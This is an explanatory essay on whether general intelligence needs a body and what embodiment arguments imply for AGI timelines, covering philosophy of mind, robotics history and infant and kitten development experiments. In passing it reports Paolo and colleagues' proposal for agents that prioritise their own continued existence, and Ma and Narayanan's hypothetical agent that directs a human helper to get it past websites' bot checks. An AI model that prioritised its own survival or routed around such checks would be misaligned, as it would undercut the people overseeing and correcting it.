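# Whether General Intelligence Requires a Body, and What Robotics Implies for AGI Timelines

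## What it means to say that intelligence needs a body

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. Dogs and warehouse robots have such bodies, and so does a figure in a physics simulator if a program steers it using what its simulated cameras would show. A chatbot that only receives and returns text does not. Since the first electronic computers, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed about whether a machine without a body could ever be as intelligent as a person. The disagreement matters to forecasters because software has improved much faster at mathematics and programming than robots have at housework. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, in which what humans find easy, such as seeing and walking, has been hard for machines, and vice versa.

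Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Surveys define the term in many ways, but two definitions matter here. On the cognitive definition, AGI is AI that matches capable humans at non-physical tasks, such as those a remote worker does. On the physical definition, it must also match humans at physical tasks when given suitable robots. Some engineers now name the two goals separately. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes AI that perceives and acts on the physical world from "conventional digital AI" and calls its end goal "Physical AGI".

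Both definitions of AGI include writing a program, a task in which the request and the result are text and a test run shows whether the program works. Only the physical definition includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which became the standard example because of a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the ABC News interview *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, he complained that each robot does one thing well and predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He said a human spends 10 or 20 years learning the steps involved, and a computer would have to go through the same learning. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) dates the prediction to 2007.

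Wozniak was only making a prediction. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes a meeting where a participant later proposed the test. The group was looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded, narrow program could not. In the test, a robot at the door of an ordinary house or apartment has to find the bell or knock, deal with whoever answers, and end up with a cup of coffee. The participant called this a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, after the early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past, so he meant it as an entry requirement. Another Foresight Institute post, *robo habilis*, treats the coffee test as a special case of AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal to judge machines by whether they can do the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson's proposal covers both definitions of AGI, since some jobs require physical work and others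 can be done entirely on a computer.

The coffee test requires both working out what to do and physically doing it, and a robot that fails may lack either ability. Suppose a visitor who has never made coffee walks through the house with a phone, sends pictures to a chatbot and follows its instructions. If she gets her coffee, the chatbot has done the recognising and planning, and she has done the walking, gripping and pouring.

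### Four claims

The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean any of four things, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

The constitution claim is that bodily processes are part of what thinking is, so nothing without a body thinks. It comes from embodied cognition, a research programme in psychology and philosophy whose members hold that cognitive science has focused too much on the brain and too little on the rest of the body. Everyone agrees that bodies affect thinking, but the constitution claim goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* illustrates the difference with a scone: baking powder and a hot oven both make it rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, give the example of a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car, but fuel isn't, since a car with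 an empty tank is still a car.

Newen and Gallagher also distinguish weak embodiment from strong embodiment. According to weak embodiment, the brain areas that normally handle sensation and movement contribute to higher thought. For instance, the area for the foot becomes active when a person hears the verb "kick". According to strong embodiment, features outside the nervous system, such as posture, movement or the workings of the gut, make up part of a mental process. Only strong embodiment counts against intelligence in a machine without a body. Weak embodiment concerns which internal circuits take part, and it doesn't rule out a computer having circuits that do a similar job. Even strong embodiment, as its defenders usually argue for it, concerns particular human abilities, whereas the constitution claim covers all thinking in any system and so requires much more proof.

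If the constitution claim is true, a bodiless machine will never think. The effect on AGI forecasts is less clear, because the cognitive definition of AGI concerns what a system can do. A machine that wrote software and managed projects as well as a capable human would meet that definition even if it did not think. The constitution claim supports a later date for AGI only with the further premise that a system that does not think will eventually fail at some of the tasks AGI must perform. Together, the claim and this premise rule out bodiless AGI altogether.

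The learning claim is that general intelligence can be acquired only through physical interaction and, in some versions, through interaction with other people as well. A mind might therefore need a body while it develops but not afterwards. Wozniak's reasoning about coffee, with its 10 or 20 years of practice, is a learning claim about one skill. If the general version is true, AGI on either definition has to wait until robots, or perhaps very good simulations, can supply enough experience. It is unclear how long that would take. Because software can be copied, one fleet of robots could in principle gather experience for every later copy of the model. Developers would need only enough robots for the learning, which may be far fewer than they would need for the world's physical work.

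The grounding claim is weaker. Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about, whether the system makes it with its own senses or gets it secondhand. Most adults connect the word "kettle" with kettles they have seen and used, while a dictionary connects it only with other words. According to the grounding claim, intelligence needs this connection but does not need its own body to make it. A camera or a stock of recordings might be enough, and possibly even text, since people who had handled kettles wrote it. The effect on timelines depends on which of these is enough. If text is enough, there is no delay. If pictures and video are enough, the delay is small because developers have had the material for years. If the system has to make the connection through its own touch and movement, the grounding claim becomes the learning claim.

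The work claim is that AI without capable robots cannot do a large share of human work, however intelligent it is. This is a claim about the economy, not about whether a machine in a data centre can reason. If it is true and the other three claims are false, the need for robots does not delay AGI on the cognitive definition, but AGI on the physical definition comes later, as does the automation of building, nursing, cooking and farming. A person can hold this view and still think the philosophical debate about bodies is entirely mistaken.

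### From Turing's two routes to language models

The British mathematician Alan Turing described how to build a thinking machine with a body and how to build one without, before anyone had tried either. *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, an essay that the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2011 and posted in 2025, revisits Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. In that paper, Turing imagined replacing the parts of a man with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and devices for handling things, all controlled remotely by an enormous computer. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical, and he remarked that the creature would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He suggested instead finding out what a "brain" more or less without a body could do in five fields: games such as chess, the learning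 of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He left the body out because of the limits of 1940s engineering, and did not argue that it was irrelevant to intelligence.

Turing (1950) returned to the choice at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced what is now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Researchers could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought they should try both. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, stresses that Turing cared most about teaching and believed that a child, human or machine, becomes intelligent only through education.

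By 1950 Turing seems to have thought that a mind did not need much of a body. His machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but this did not worry him because of the example of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Her case showed, he wrote, that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller did have hands, and her teacher spelled words into them, so her case is better evidence about the need for eyes and ears than about the need for a body. Turing's estimates of memory also suggest that he thought a mind could do without much of a body. He put the brain's capacity at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, inclined to the lower values, and guessed that most of it stored visual impressions and only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He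 would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to do well in his test, "at any rate against a blind man".

Researchers mostly worked on abstract tasks such as chess. Brooks observes that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI's first decade, and he credits Turing with having set or predicted that direction. Turing's 1948 list probably predicted it rather than set it, since by Brooks's account the paper was not published until 1970. The dominant method was symbolic AI, in which a program stores facts as symbols and applies explicit rules to them.

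Some symbolic programs did have bodies. Between 1966 and 1972, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot that moved through a room, avoiding blocks or pushing them. A camera took pictures, a computer turned the pictures into a symbolic description of the room, a planning program called STRIPS worked out a series of actions, and the robot carried them out before the cycle repeated. Some tasks took days, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the engineers had to arrange the room carefully so that the computer could interpret the pictures. Shakey's body supplied data and carried out the planned actions, while everything anyone would have called thinking took place in the symbolic description.

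In the 1980s and 1990s, Brooks built robots that had no internal description of the world. Their sensors connected directly to mechanisms for producing behaviour. One robot, Allen, had three such mechanisms in layers. Wander sent it in a random direction. Explore steered it towards a target and could suppress Wander. Avoid took over when the sensors detected an obstacle, and made the robot stop and turn. Each movement changed what the sensors received, and the new readings triggered the next movement, so Allen didn't need a map that could be out of date. Brooks described this as letting a robot "use the world as its own model". His robots could move through cluttered places where Shakey would have been lost, and some of them collected empty soda cans. The approach later influenced the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

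It is a separate question whether anything like human thought could develop from such layers. The philosopher Mohan Matthen describes an animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and works out how to get from B to C. It is hard to see how it could do so without some internal record of where the three places are in relation to each other. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio point to thoughts about things that can't be perceived, such as unicorns, or what would happen if one sawed through a tree from this side. Allen is good evidence that moving around competently takes less internal modelling than symbolic AI had assumed. It is not evidence for the learning claim, because Brooks designed the three layers himself instead of having the robot learn them. But Brooks did bring the social version of the learning claim into robotics. He took the idea of "cultural search", that people learn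 largely from the other people around them, from the 1948 paper, and he counts it and embodiment as the two foundations of his later work.

Large language models revived the question because they got so far without a body. A large language model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and program code. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely, repeating this for trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. A multimodal model also learns from material such as captioned pictures, sound and video, which the system converts into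 the same numerical form as the text.

Neither kind of model has a body. A multimodal model has been shown many pictures of kettles, but always from where somebody else held the camera, and it could not walk around a kettle to see the back or lift it to find out how heavy it was. Any grounding this provides is second-hand. Many current models are an intermediate case because they work as agents in software, where they run a program, read the error message and try again. This gives them the feedback on their own actions that defenders of the learning claim value, though they act only on files.

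Tan and Jaiswal (2023) responded to these models in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, arguing that a system needs embodiment both to achieve AGI and to demonstrate it convincingly. No objective test is generally accepted, so people have to judge whether a system has achieved AGI, and Tan and Jaiswal think a system that had only language, or could not succeed in the real world, would convince nobody. They could be right about demonstrating AGI even if they are wrong about achieving it. AGI would then exist for some time before most people admitted it, and forecasters would have to specify whether they were predicting when it would be achieved or when it would be recognized.

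### Which evidence bears on which claim

The constitution claim depends mostly on philosophical argument. Experiments can show that human thinking draws on the body. But in the strict sense that Newen and Gallagher set out, a constitutive part of a process is one without which the process could not occur in any possible world, and experiments on humans cannot show that. Newen and Gallagher expect the dispute to stay unresolvable until the parties agree on some of the central concepts. A successful machine without a body would not settle it either, because a defender of the claim can always reply that the machine is not thinking.

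The learning claim is easier to test. Scientists can restrict how young animals move, follow children as they begin to crawl, and study people who grew up with unusual bodies or without one of the senses. But all of these subjects have brains that evolved to control bodies, so the finding that kittens need to walk in order to see properly applies to computers only by analogy. Models trained without bodies are a more direct test. The claim is that general intelligence can be learned only through physical interaction, so one clear case of general intelligence without it would refute the claim, while any number of failures might be due to poor data or a poor training method. These models also provide evidence about the grounding claim, particularly where researchers can compare one that learned from text alone with one that also learned from images. Using such a model to control a robot shows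 whether what it learned from text or images helps it deal with real objects.

Evaluating the work claim requires different evidence: what robots can learn to do, what they do for paying customers, how much of the economy is physical, and how quickly factories could build robots. None of this would show whether a machine without a body can think. A robot that drops a coffee cup, for example, may understand what a cup is but have fingers that can't grip it reliably.

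## Philosophical arguments for and against the need for a body

According to some arguments for the need for a body, a machine without one would not understand or experience anything. According to others, it would fail at some task. Only the second claim matters for timelines, because AGI is defined by what a system can do. The best-known arguments often conflate the two claims, so it helps to ask what a machine without a body would get wrong if the argument were sound.

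In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with Chinese characters and a book of rules for which ones to pass out in reply to those that come in. The conversation seems perfect to Chinese speakers outside, but the person in the room doesn't understand it. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols cannot amount to understanding. Because he stipulated that the answers are perfect, his argument doesn't imply that a system without understanding would perform worse. It also doesn't support the need for a body. When critics proposed giving the system cameras and microphones, he replied, according to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), that these would supply "just more Chinese".

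### Dictionaries and octopuses

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew a different lesson from the room in 1990. He asked how a program's symbols could have meaning for the program itself and not only for the people who read them, and he called this the symbol grounding problem. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) retells his illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of shapes, finds other strings of shapes, looks those up and finds more. The argument runs:

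1. A symbol that leads only to other symbols has no meaning of its own.
2. In a symbolic AI program, every symbol leads only to other symbols.
3. So the program's symbols have no meaning of their own.

Any meaning users find in the symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as Harnad puts it in a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

Harnad's argument that symbols need grounding requires less than people often assume. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), a learner has to ground only some words, probably through her senses and movements, and can then learn all the rest from definitions. Harnad proposed linking symbols to two kinds of internal representation, one that preserves the shapes objects project onto the sense organs and one that picks out the features members of a category share. A fixed camera connected to an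 image-recognition network could arguably supply both. His argument therefore supports the need for grounding but gives no reason to think that a system must walk around or pick things up.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt that even this remedy works. If a system links the word "football" to stored images of a pitch and stored sensations of kicking, it has only linked one internal state to another, which doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a pitch. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: linking a word to the thing itself (referential grounding), to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed they are talking about, or to a store of facts. Only referential grounding explains how a word can be about something outside the system.

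Philosophers of cognitive science say they mostly agree that an internal state must meet two conditions to refer to something outside. First, it must carry information about the thing because the thing causes it, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, it must have acquired the job of carrying that information, through evolution or learning. This second condition makes error possible, and smoke can't be mistaken because it has no such job. Some cells in the visual cortex have the job of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so, and a cell that fires when there is no edge has made a mistake.

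Neither ingredient involves a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have both, particularly those that developers have tuned with human ratings. These models learn from text written by people who dealt with the things they wrote about, so a causal chain runs from those things through the people to the model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant called a sensorigraph to show that rich senses are a separate matter. It records all of a person's sensations and movements from birth. Engineers then train a network on recordings from millions of people to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in a way no text model can, but like a text model, it would have only a record of people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that it would have far more information and might well produce more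 convincing language, but they call this a difference of degree. If they are right, developers could get the extra information by putting recording equipment on people, without building robots.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises an obvious objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who decline to say whether language models understand anything. If referential grounding isn't evidence of understanding, what does it achieve? That is a fair question from anyone who wants to know whether chatbots understand, but it makes no difference to a forecast of AGI timelines.

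The octopus thought experiment is different because its inventors did predict a failure. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages without ever seeing what they are about. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought a castaway would eventually notice the deception. If she asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have no sensible reply because it has never perceived the objects involved. The philosopher Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes their general conclusion that a system trained only on the form of language "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

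The octopus argument has done badly as a prediction about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that such models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind. A stricter test would have the castaway build the catapult and fire it, since a plausible answer may not produce a working catapult. Defenders can also say that the octopus overheard only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read a great deal about levers and catapults. But that would mean the octopus fails because it has heard too little, which more text would fix without any physical contact with coconuts.

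### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), based his case for the need for a body on skill, which he analysed using ideas from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of both philosophers. Someone trying to make out an unclear sound, for example, tilts her head until she hears it best. She doesn't calculate an angle, but is guided by a bodily sense of tension that eases as she gets closer. Merleau-Ponty called the state she is drawn towards a maximal grip on the situation. A better grasp of a situation allows a finer response, which in turn reveals more of the situation, and he called this larger loop the intentional arc.

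Dreyfus added a point about relevance. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and something has to select the resemblances that matter. A tree stump is like a chair to a tired walker and like a table to a hungry one with sandwiches. For Dreyfus, the selecting is done by the body's abilities and the agent's needs. Applied to computers, the argument is roughly this:

1. Everyday skill consists in responding to what matters in a situation, and nobody can state it fully as rules.
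2. What matters depends on what a body can do and what it needs.
3. A computer has only the facts and rules that programmers write into it.
4. So computers will not match everyday human skill.

This argument is about capability, and it was a good argument against symbolic AI. Shakey's engineers had to arrange the room to suit the program because they could not write down enough about ordinary rooms. The third premise does not hold for neural networks, which learn to recognise a face or continue a sentence from examples rather than from written rules. It is still disputed whether a system can acquire the sense of what matters from what people have recorded, or only by having and using a body.

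Chalmers thinks a system can learn a lot from records. He cites work in which brief further training adapts a text model's internal representations to controlling a body, and he suggests that the text had already supplied much of the practical background Dreyfus thought was missing. He discusses this in only a few sentences, and tests on actual robots are better evidence than his reading of the early results.

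Rafiee and Sutton disagree, and they use an example from the philosophers Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow follows green. When the light breaks, or when someone has to stop the traffic, the system has no other knowledge to use because it has only tracked the sequence. An agent that has learned by acting can try something and see what happens.

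The example is a strong objection to a system that has only watched working traffic lights. It is weaker against one that has also read repair manuals, and has almost no force against a software agent that can change a setting and check the result. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he and Rafiee consider it the part of AI closest to their view. Much of reinforcement learning takes place in games and simulations. Sutton and Rafiee end by asking whether embodiment in AI should mean a robot body or could mean "a software agent with tools and APIs" (APIs let one program give commands to another). If a software agent counts, their argument for embodiment doesn't imply that AGI must wait for robots.

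### Having something to lose

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Its central example is the living organism, which has to keep rebuilding itself or die. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium stays alive by consuming it, and nobody had to assign it a value. Rafiee and Sutton's version of the argument starts from the premise that the world has meaning only for a system to which things matter. Things matter to a system when it has to maintain itself, since its actions can then succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Current AI systems get their standards from outside. An image classifier learns from labels that people supply, and a controller measures its distance from a target that an engineer set. A reinforcement learner does better, because it can judge a long course of action by its results, but engineers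 still define the reward. So the world does not have meaning for these systems in the way it does for a bacterium.

The enactive argument could be correct without changing any forecast, because it implies failure only if we add the premise that a system with nothing of its own at stake will perform worse. A chess program plays for a goal its programmers chose, and it beats them. Most employees also work towards goals that somebody else set.

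Two groups have tried to supply that premise. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models make things up because they lack a grounded "sense of care" for the truth, and propose agents that prioritise their own continued existence. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed argument. An embodied agent is part of its environment, so the environment can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its decision-making process, sometimes irreversibly. An agent that has to avoid irreversible harm for a long time does best by keeping many possible futures open. To do that in a changing world, it needs a model of cause and effect, which carries over to new situations where a memorised response would not.

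If this is right, mortality is one way to produce an agent that copes with new situations, but it may not be the only way. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) replies to arguments of this type that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a changing environment, and that an equally difficult goal in a rich enough digital environment would demand as much intelligence. Paolo and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on robots either, since they count a router that learns from the traffic on a telecommunications network as embodied. Nor does the proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues, who allow degrees of embodiment in simulation, for example in a simulated agent that must keep finding some resource or see less sharply.

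### Bodily metaphor and the pure thinker

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people construct abstract concepts from bodily experience through systematic metaphors, according to the summary in *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026). For example, English speakers say that prices rise and that they grasp an idea. If all abstract concepts form this way, a machine without bodily experience has no material from which to make them.

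The argument for a body depends heavily on whether all concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers reads the psychological evidence as showing that sensory representations are part of some human concepts, such as "red", but probably not of others, such as "two". Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks that all human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that an AI system might have concepts without one. A language model can also learn existing metaphors from text. For example, it can learn that things that rise may level off or plunge, and apply this to prices, whether or not the original comparison drew on anyone's bodily experience.

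Chalmers's main target is broader. He calls it the sense-thought thesis: thinking requires having had, at some time, the capacity to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his reply works equally well if the thesis is about movement. The reply is an argument from what one can conceive:

1. One can conceive, without evident contradiction, of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images.
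2. What one can conceive in this way is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. Nobody has found such a reason.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and thinking does not require senses.

The idea dates back at least to the eleventh century, when Avicenna described a man whom God creates in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. He held that the man would still know that he existed. Chalmers starts with an easier case, an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

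He spends most of his argument on the third step. He considers five theories that would rule out a pure thinker if they held for all thought: that sensory experience is part of every concept, that every thought depends on relations to the environment, that all thinking extends into external tools, that all thinking involves the body, and that all thinking involves movement. He finds each theory plausible for some thought but poorly supported for all thought. He acknowledges that these replies are quick and far from conclusive. A defender of the constitution claim can say that the bodiless arithmetician only seems conceivable, as water without hydrogen seems conceivable to someone who knows no chemistry.

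Chalmers's second line of defence matters more for forecasting than his first. Suppose scientists discovered that human thinking has a hidden essence that requires a body. A machine without that essence would by definition not be thinking. It would instead be doing what Chalmers calls "schminking", which could meet every other test for thinking, such as proving the same theorems. The embodiment theorist would be right about the word "thinking", but the date of AGI on the cognitive definition would not change.

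Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have limits. It could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", and probably not "walking" or "dancing". It could think about Barack Obama only as whoever fits a certain description. Language removes some of these limits, since a system that reads about Obama has a causal connection to him through the people who wrote the text. To assess the remaining limits, Chalmers uses the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she gains an experience and a concept, but he doubts that these would let an ideal reasoner answer any question she could not answer before. A real person in Mary's position might well answer some questions better, and real machines aren't ideal reasoners either.

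His argument also barely addresses learning. Avicenna's man comes into existence "fully developed", so the story skips the years when, according to the learning claim, a body is indispensable. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very probably never come to think. If the pure thinker is possible, thought can exist without a body, but it might still be impossible to produce such a thinker by training.

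### Functionalism and grounding without a body

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief or a plan because of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. If a computer can have states that play the same role, it can have beliefs and plans, whatever it is made of. On this view, a mind does not need flesh, but it might still need a body, because some of the required functions might involve controlling one. A functionalist who argues that intelligence needs no body has to say which functions intelligence requires and show that each can work without one.

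Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a physical body. From five published definitions of intelligence, they extract four abilities that they argue would together satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think prediction does not even need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone. Motivation, they argue, requires ranking some states of the world above others, and the ranking must come from outside the symbols, but human feedback can provide it. Understanding causes requires an environment where the agent can act and see what changes, which a computer system with consistent rules can provide. For learning from experience, they cite programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error.

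They illustrate this with an agent on a server that must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It writes files as its memory, makes its own tools, sells code fixes and data processing, and drops work that pays badly. A human helper transfers money and gets past the checks websites use to block bots, but must follow the agent's instructions and may not contribute ideas.

The helper only slightly weakens the example, since websites reserve those steps for people no matter how intelligent the agent is. The larger problem is that Ma and Narayanan assume, without argument, an agent good enough to succeed. A defender of the learning claim would say that nobody can train such an agent without giving it a body at some stage, and describing the agent doesn't answer that objection. The evidence for the four abilities also comes from different systems, so it doesn't show that a single bodiless system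 can have them all at a human level. And as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge, the conclusion follows only if one accepts their four-part definition.

Their one concession about timelines is that they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to build. They also say that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition, which matters mostly for AGI on the physical definition. Their own example slightly weakens their claim about the order of arrival, because the agent in it works on the internet, which already exists and didn't have to be built for it.

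### The inference from the human case

A simpler argument underlies many of these: every known general intelligence has a body, so every possible one must. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) come close to stating it in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They observe that "the only agreed-upon examples we have of intelligent agents" are embodied, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. On these two grounds, they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Paolo and colleagues also note that all known intelligence is embodied, and call embodied AI the "necessary next step" towards general AI.

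All existing intelligent agents have bodies, but they also have cells, parents and a need for food, and nobody concludes that an intelligent machine must have parents. Singling out the body requires a separate account of what it contributes that nothing else could, and that account would then support the conclusion with little help from the survey of animals. Ma and Narayanan likewise object that the embodiment of all existing intelligent agents does not show that intelligence requires it. The inference treats the way humans came to think as a requirement for thinking. Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence", and an existence proof shows that one route to intelligence is possible without ruling out others.

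Fellous and colleagues also offer a separate account, which deserves more attention than the survey. An agent that explores, changes its surroundings and is changed by them gains the experience it needs to understand its environment, along with rewards and punishments that mean something to it. This is a version of the learning claim, and it might be correct. It may not require hardware, though, because Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system with sensors and actuators as embodied, while Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world. An agent that became generally intelligent inside a physics simulator, without a robot, would therefore confirm both Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis and Ma and Narayanan's conclusion.

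Bakshi acknowledges that the inference is weak but still argues that AGI needs much more than larger models. He describes human intelligence as "a sample of one" and proposes that something counts as a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire competence in some substantial class of tasks, however much time and information it had. This is the right standard, but researchers would still have to show that a body meets it.

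Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which they say language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. If the simulated kind can do the work, the two differ only in understanding. Spiegel makes a claim about capability instead in *AGI is Not Multimodal*. He predicts that combining models of text, images and other kinds of data is "sure to fail in the near term" to produce human-level AGI, which he says must be capable of three things: sensorimotor reasoning, motion planning and social coordination. The first two belong mainly to the physical definition. Almost any remote job requires social coordination, but remote workers manage it through messages and video calls.

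## Experiments on young animals and children

People who hold the learning claim, that general intelligence can be acquired only through physical interaction, usually argue from how babies develop. Linda Smith and Michael Gasser made the case to AI researchers in a 2005 paper, *The Development of Embodied Cognition*. They argue that babies learn so much because they see, hear and feel the same event at once, which lets each sense check the others, and because they do things without knowing what will happen. In one of their examples, researchers tie a ribbon from a three-month-old's ankle to a mobile above the cot. The baby kicks, the mobile jiggles, and soon the baby kicks much more, having discovered both the problem and the solution by moving about. Smith and Gasser think that starting out as a baby in a physical and social world is crucial to humans' flexible intelligence.

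The baby with the ribbon clearly learns by acting, but it might have learned as much by watching. To find out, an experimenter has to show two learners the same things and let only one of them act.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Richard Held and Alan Hein experimented on ten pairs of kittens in 1963. They kept most of the kittens in the dark until one of each pair was strong enough to pull the other. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls, where one kitten walked in a harness while the other rode in a gondola at the opposite end of a pivoting bar. A linkage copied the walker's turns, so both kittens saw much the same stripes go past.

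After about 30 hours of this, the walkers behaved like ordinary kittens. When an experimenter lowered one towards a table, it stretched out its paws. On a board between a shallow drop and a deep one under glass (a "visual cliff"), it always climbed down on the shallow side. The riders did not put out their paws, and they showed no preference for the shallow side. Their eyes could follow a moving object, but they had not learned to guide their limbs by what they saw.

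The kittens that rode in the gondola caught up after two days of running freely in a lit room, so the damage was not permanent. Walking also may not have been what mattered. A kitten in a gondola can't change the view by moving its legs, so it may stop paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later kept dark-reared kittens still but gave them moving things to watch, and reported that these kittens also learned to avoid the deep side.

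Hein wrote in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* that kittens cannot learn to reach for things by sight until they have learned to walk by sight. He suspected that both abilities depend on eye movements, which might connect sight with action from birth. If so, the movement a kitten needs could be as small as an eye movement.

### Crawling and the fear of heights

In a 1992 study, Joseph Campos and colleagues asked a similar question about human babies by lowering them towards each side of a visual cliff and recording their heart rates. Over the deep side, heart rates rose only in the babies who could already crawl. Early crawlers might differ from late ones in other ways, so in 2013 Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues randomly assigned some babies who could not yet crawl to practise driving a small motorised cart. The drivers' heart rates later rose more over the deep side than those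 of babies without a cart.

This is good evidence that the wariness comes from moving around and not just from getting older. But the carts gave babies both motion and control over it, so the babies without carts might have learned the same thing if somebody had pushed them around the room.

Karen Adolph doubts that babies learn a fear of heights at all. In 2000 she tested nine-month-olds who had months of practice at sitting but only weeks at crawling. When they sat at the edge of a gap that was too wide, they avoided leaning out for a toy. On hands and knees, the same babies went straight over the edge, and an experimenter had to catch them. A baby who had learned that drops are dangerous should have avoided them in both positions. Adolph concluded that babies learn what they can do in one posture and have to learn it again for the next. This learning takes a lot of practice. *A Pre‐registered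 sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from Adolph's group showing that toddlers learning to walk take more than 2,000 steps an hour and fall 17 times.

If Adolph is right, her results weaken the support these experiments give to the strongest form of the learning claim. What a baby learns about gaps while sitting doesn't even help it when it crawls, so it is hard to see how those lessons could be the foundation for algebra. Such lessons matter much more for robots, which have to learn what their own bodies can do.

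### Sticky mittens

Babies normally start reaching successfully for objects at four to six months. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds an early start with Velcro-covered mittens. For ten minutes a day over two weeks, parents set out light toys that stuck to the mittens when the baby swatted them. The trained babies later made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies. They also looked at the toys for 68 seconds, compared with 33.

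The untrained babies had missed out on the toys and parental attention as well as the grasping. Klaus Libertus and Needham therefore added a group that watched while their parents moved the toys and touched them to the babies' hands. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), a review of 17 follow-up studies, reports that babies with sticky mittens went from spending 12% of the test reaching and grasping to 30%, while the added group went from 5% to 12%. Both groups more than doubled their time, but the sticky-mittens group started well ahead. A year later, the babies who had worn sticky mittens still handled toys more than the others did, but they might have done so without any training.

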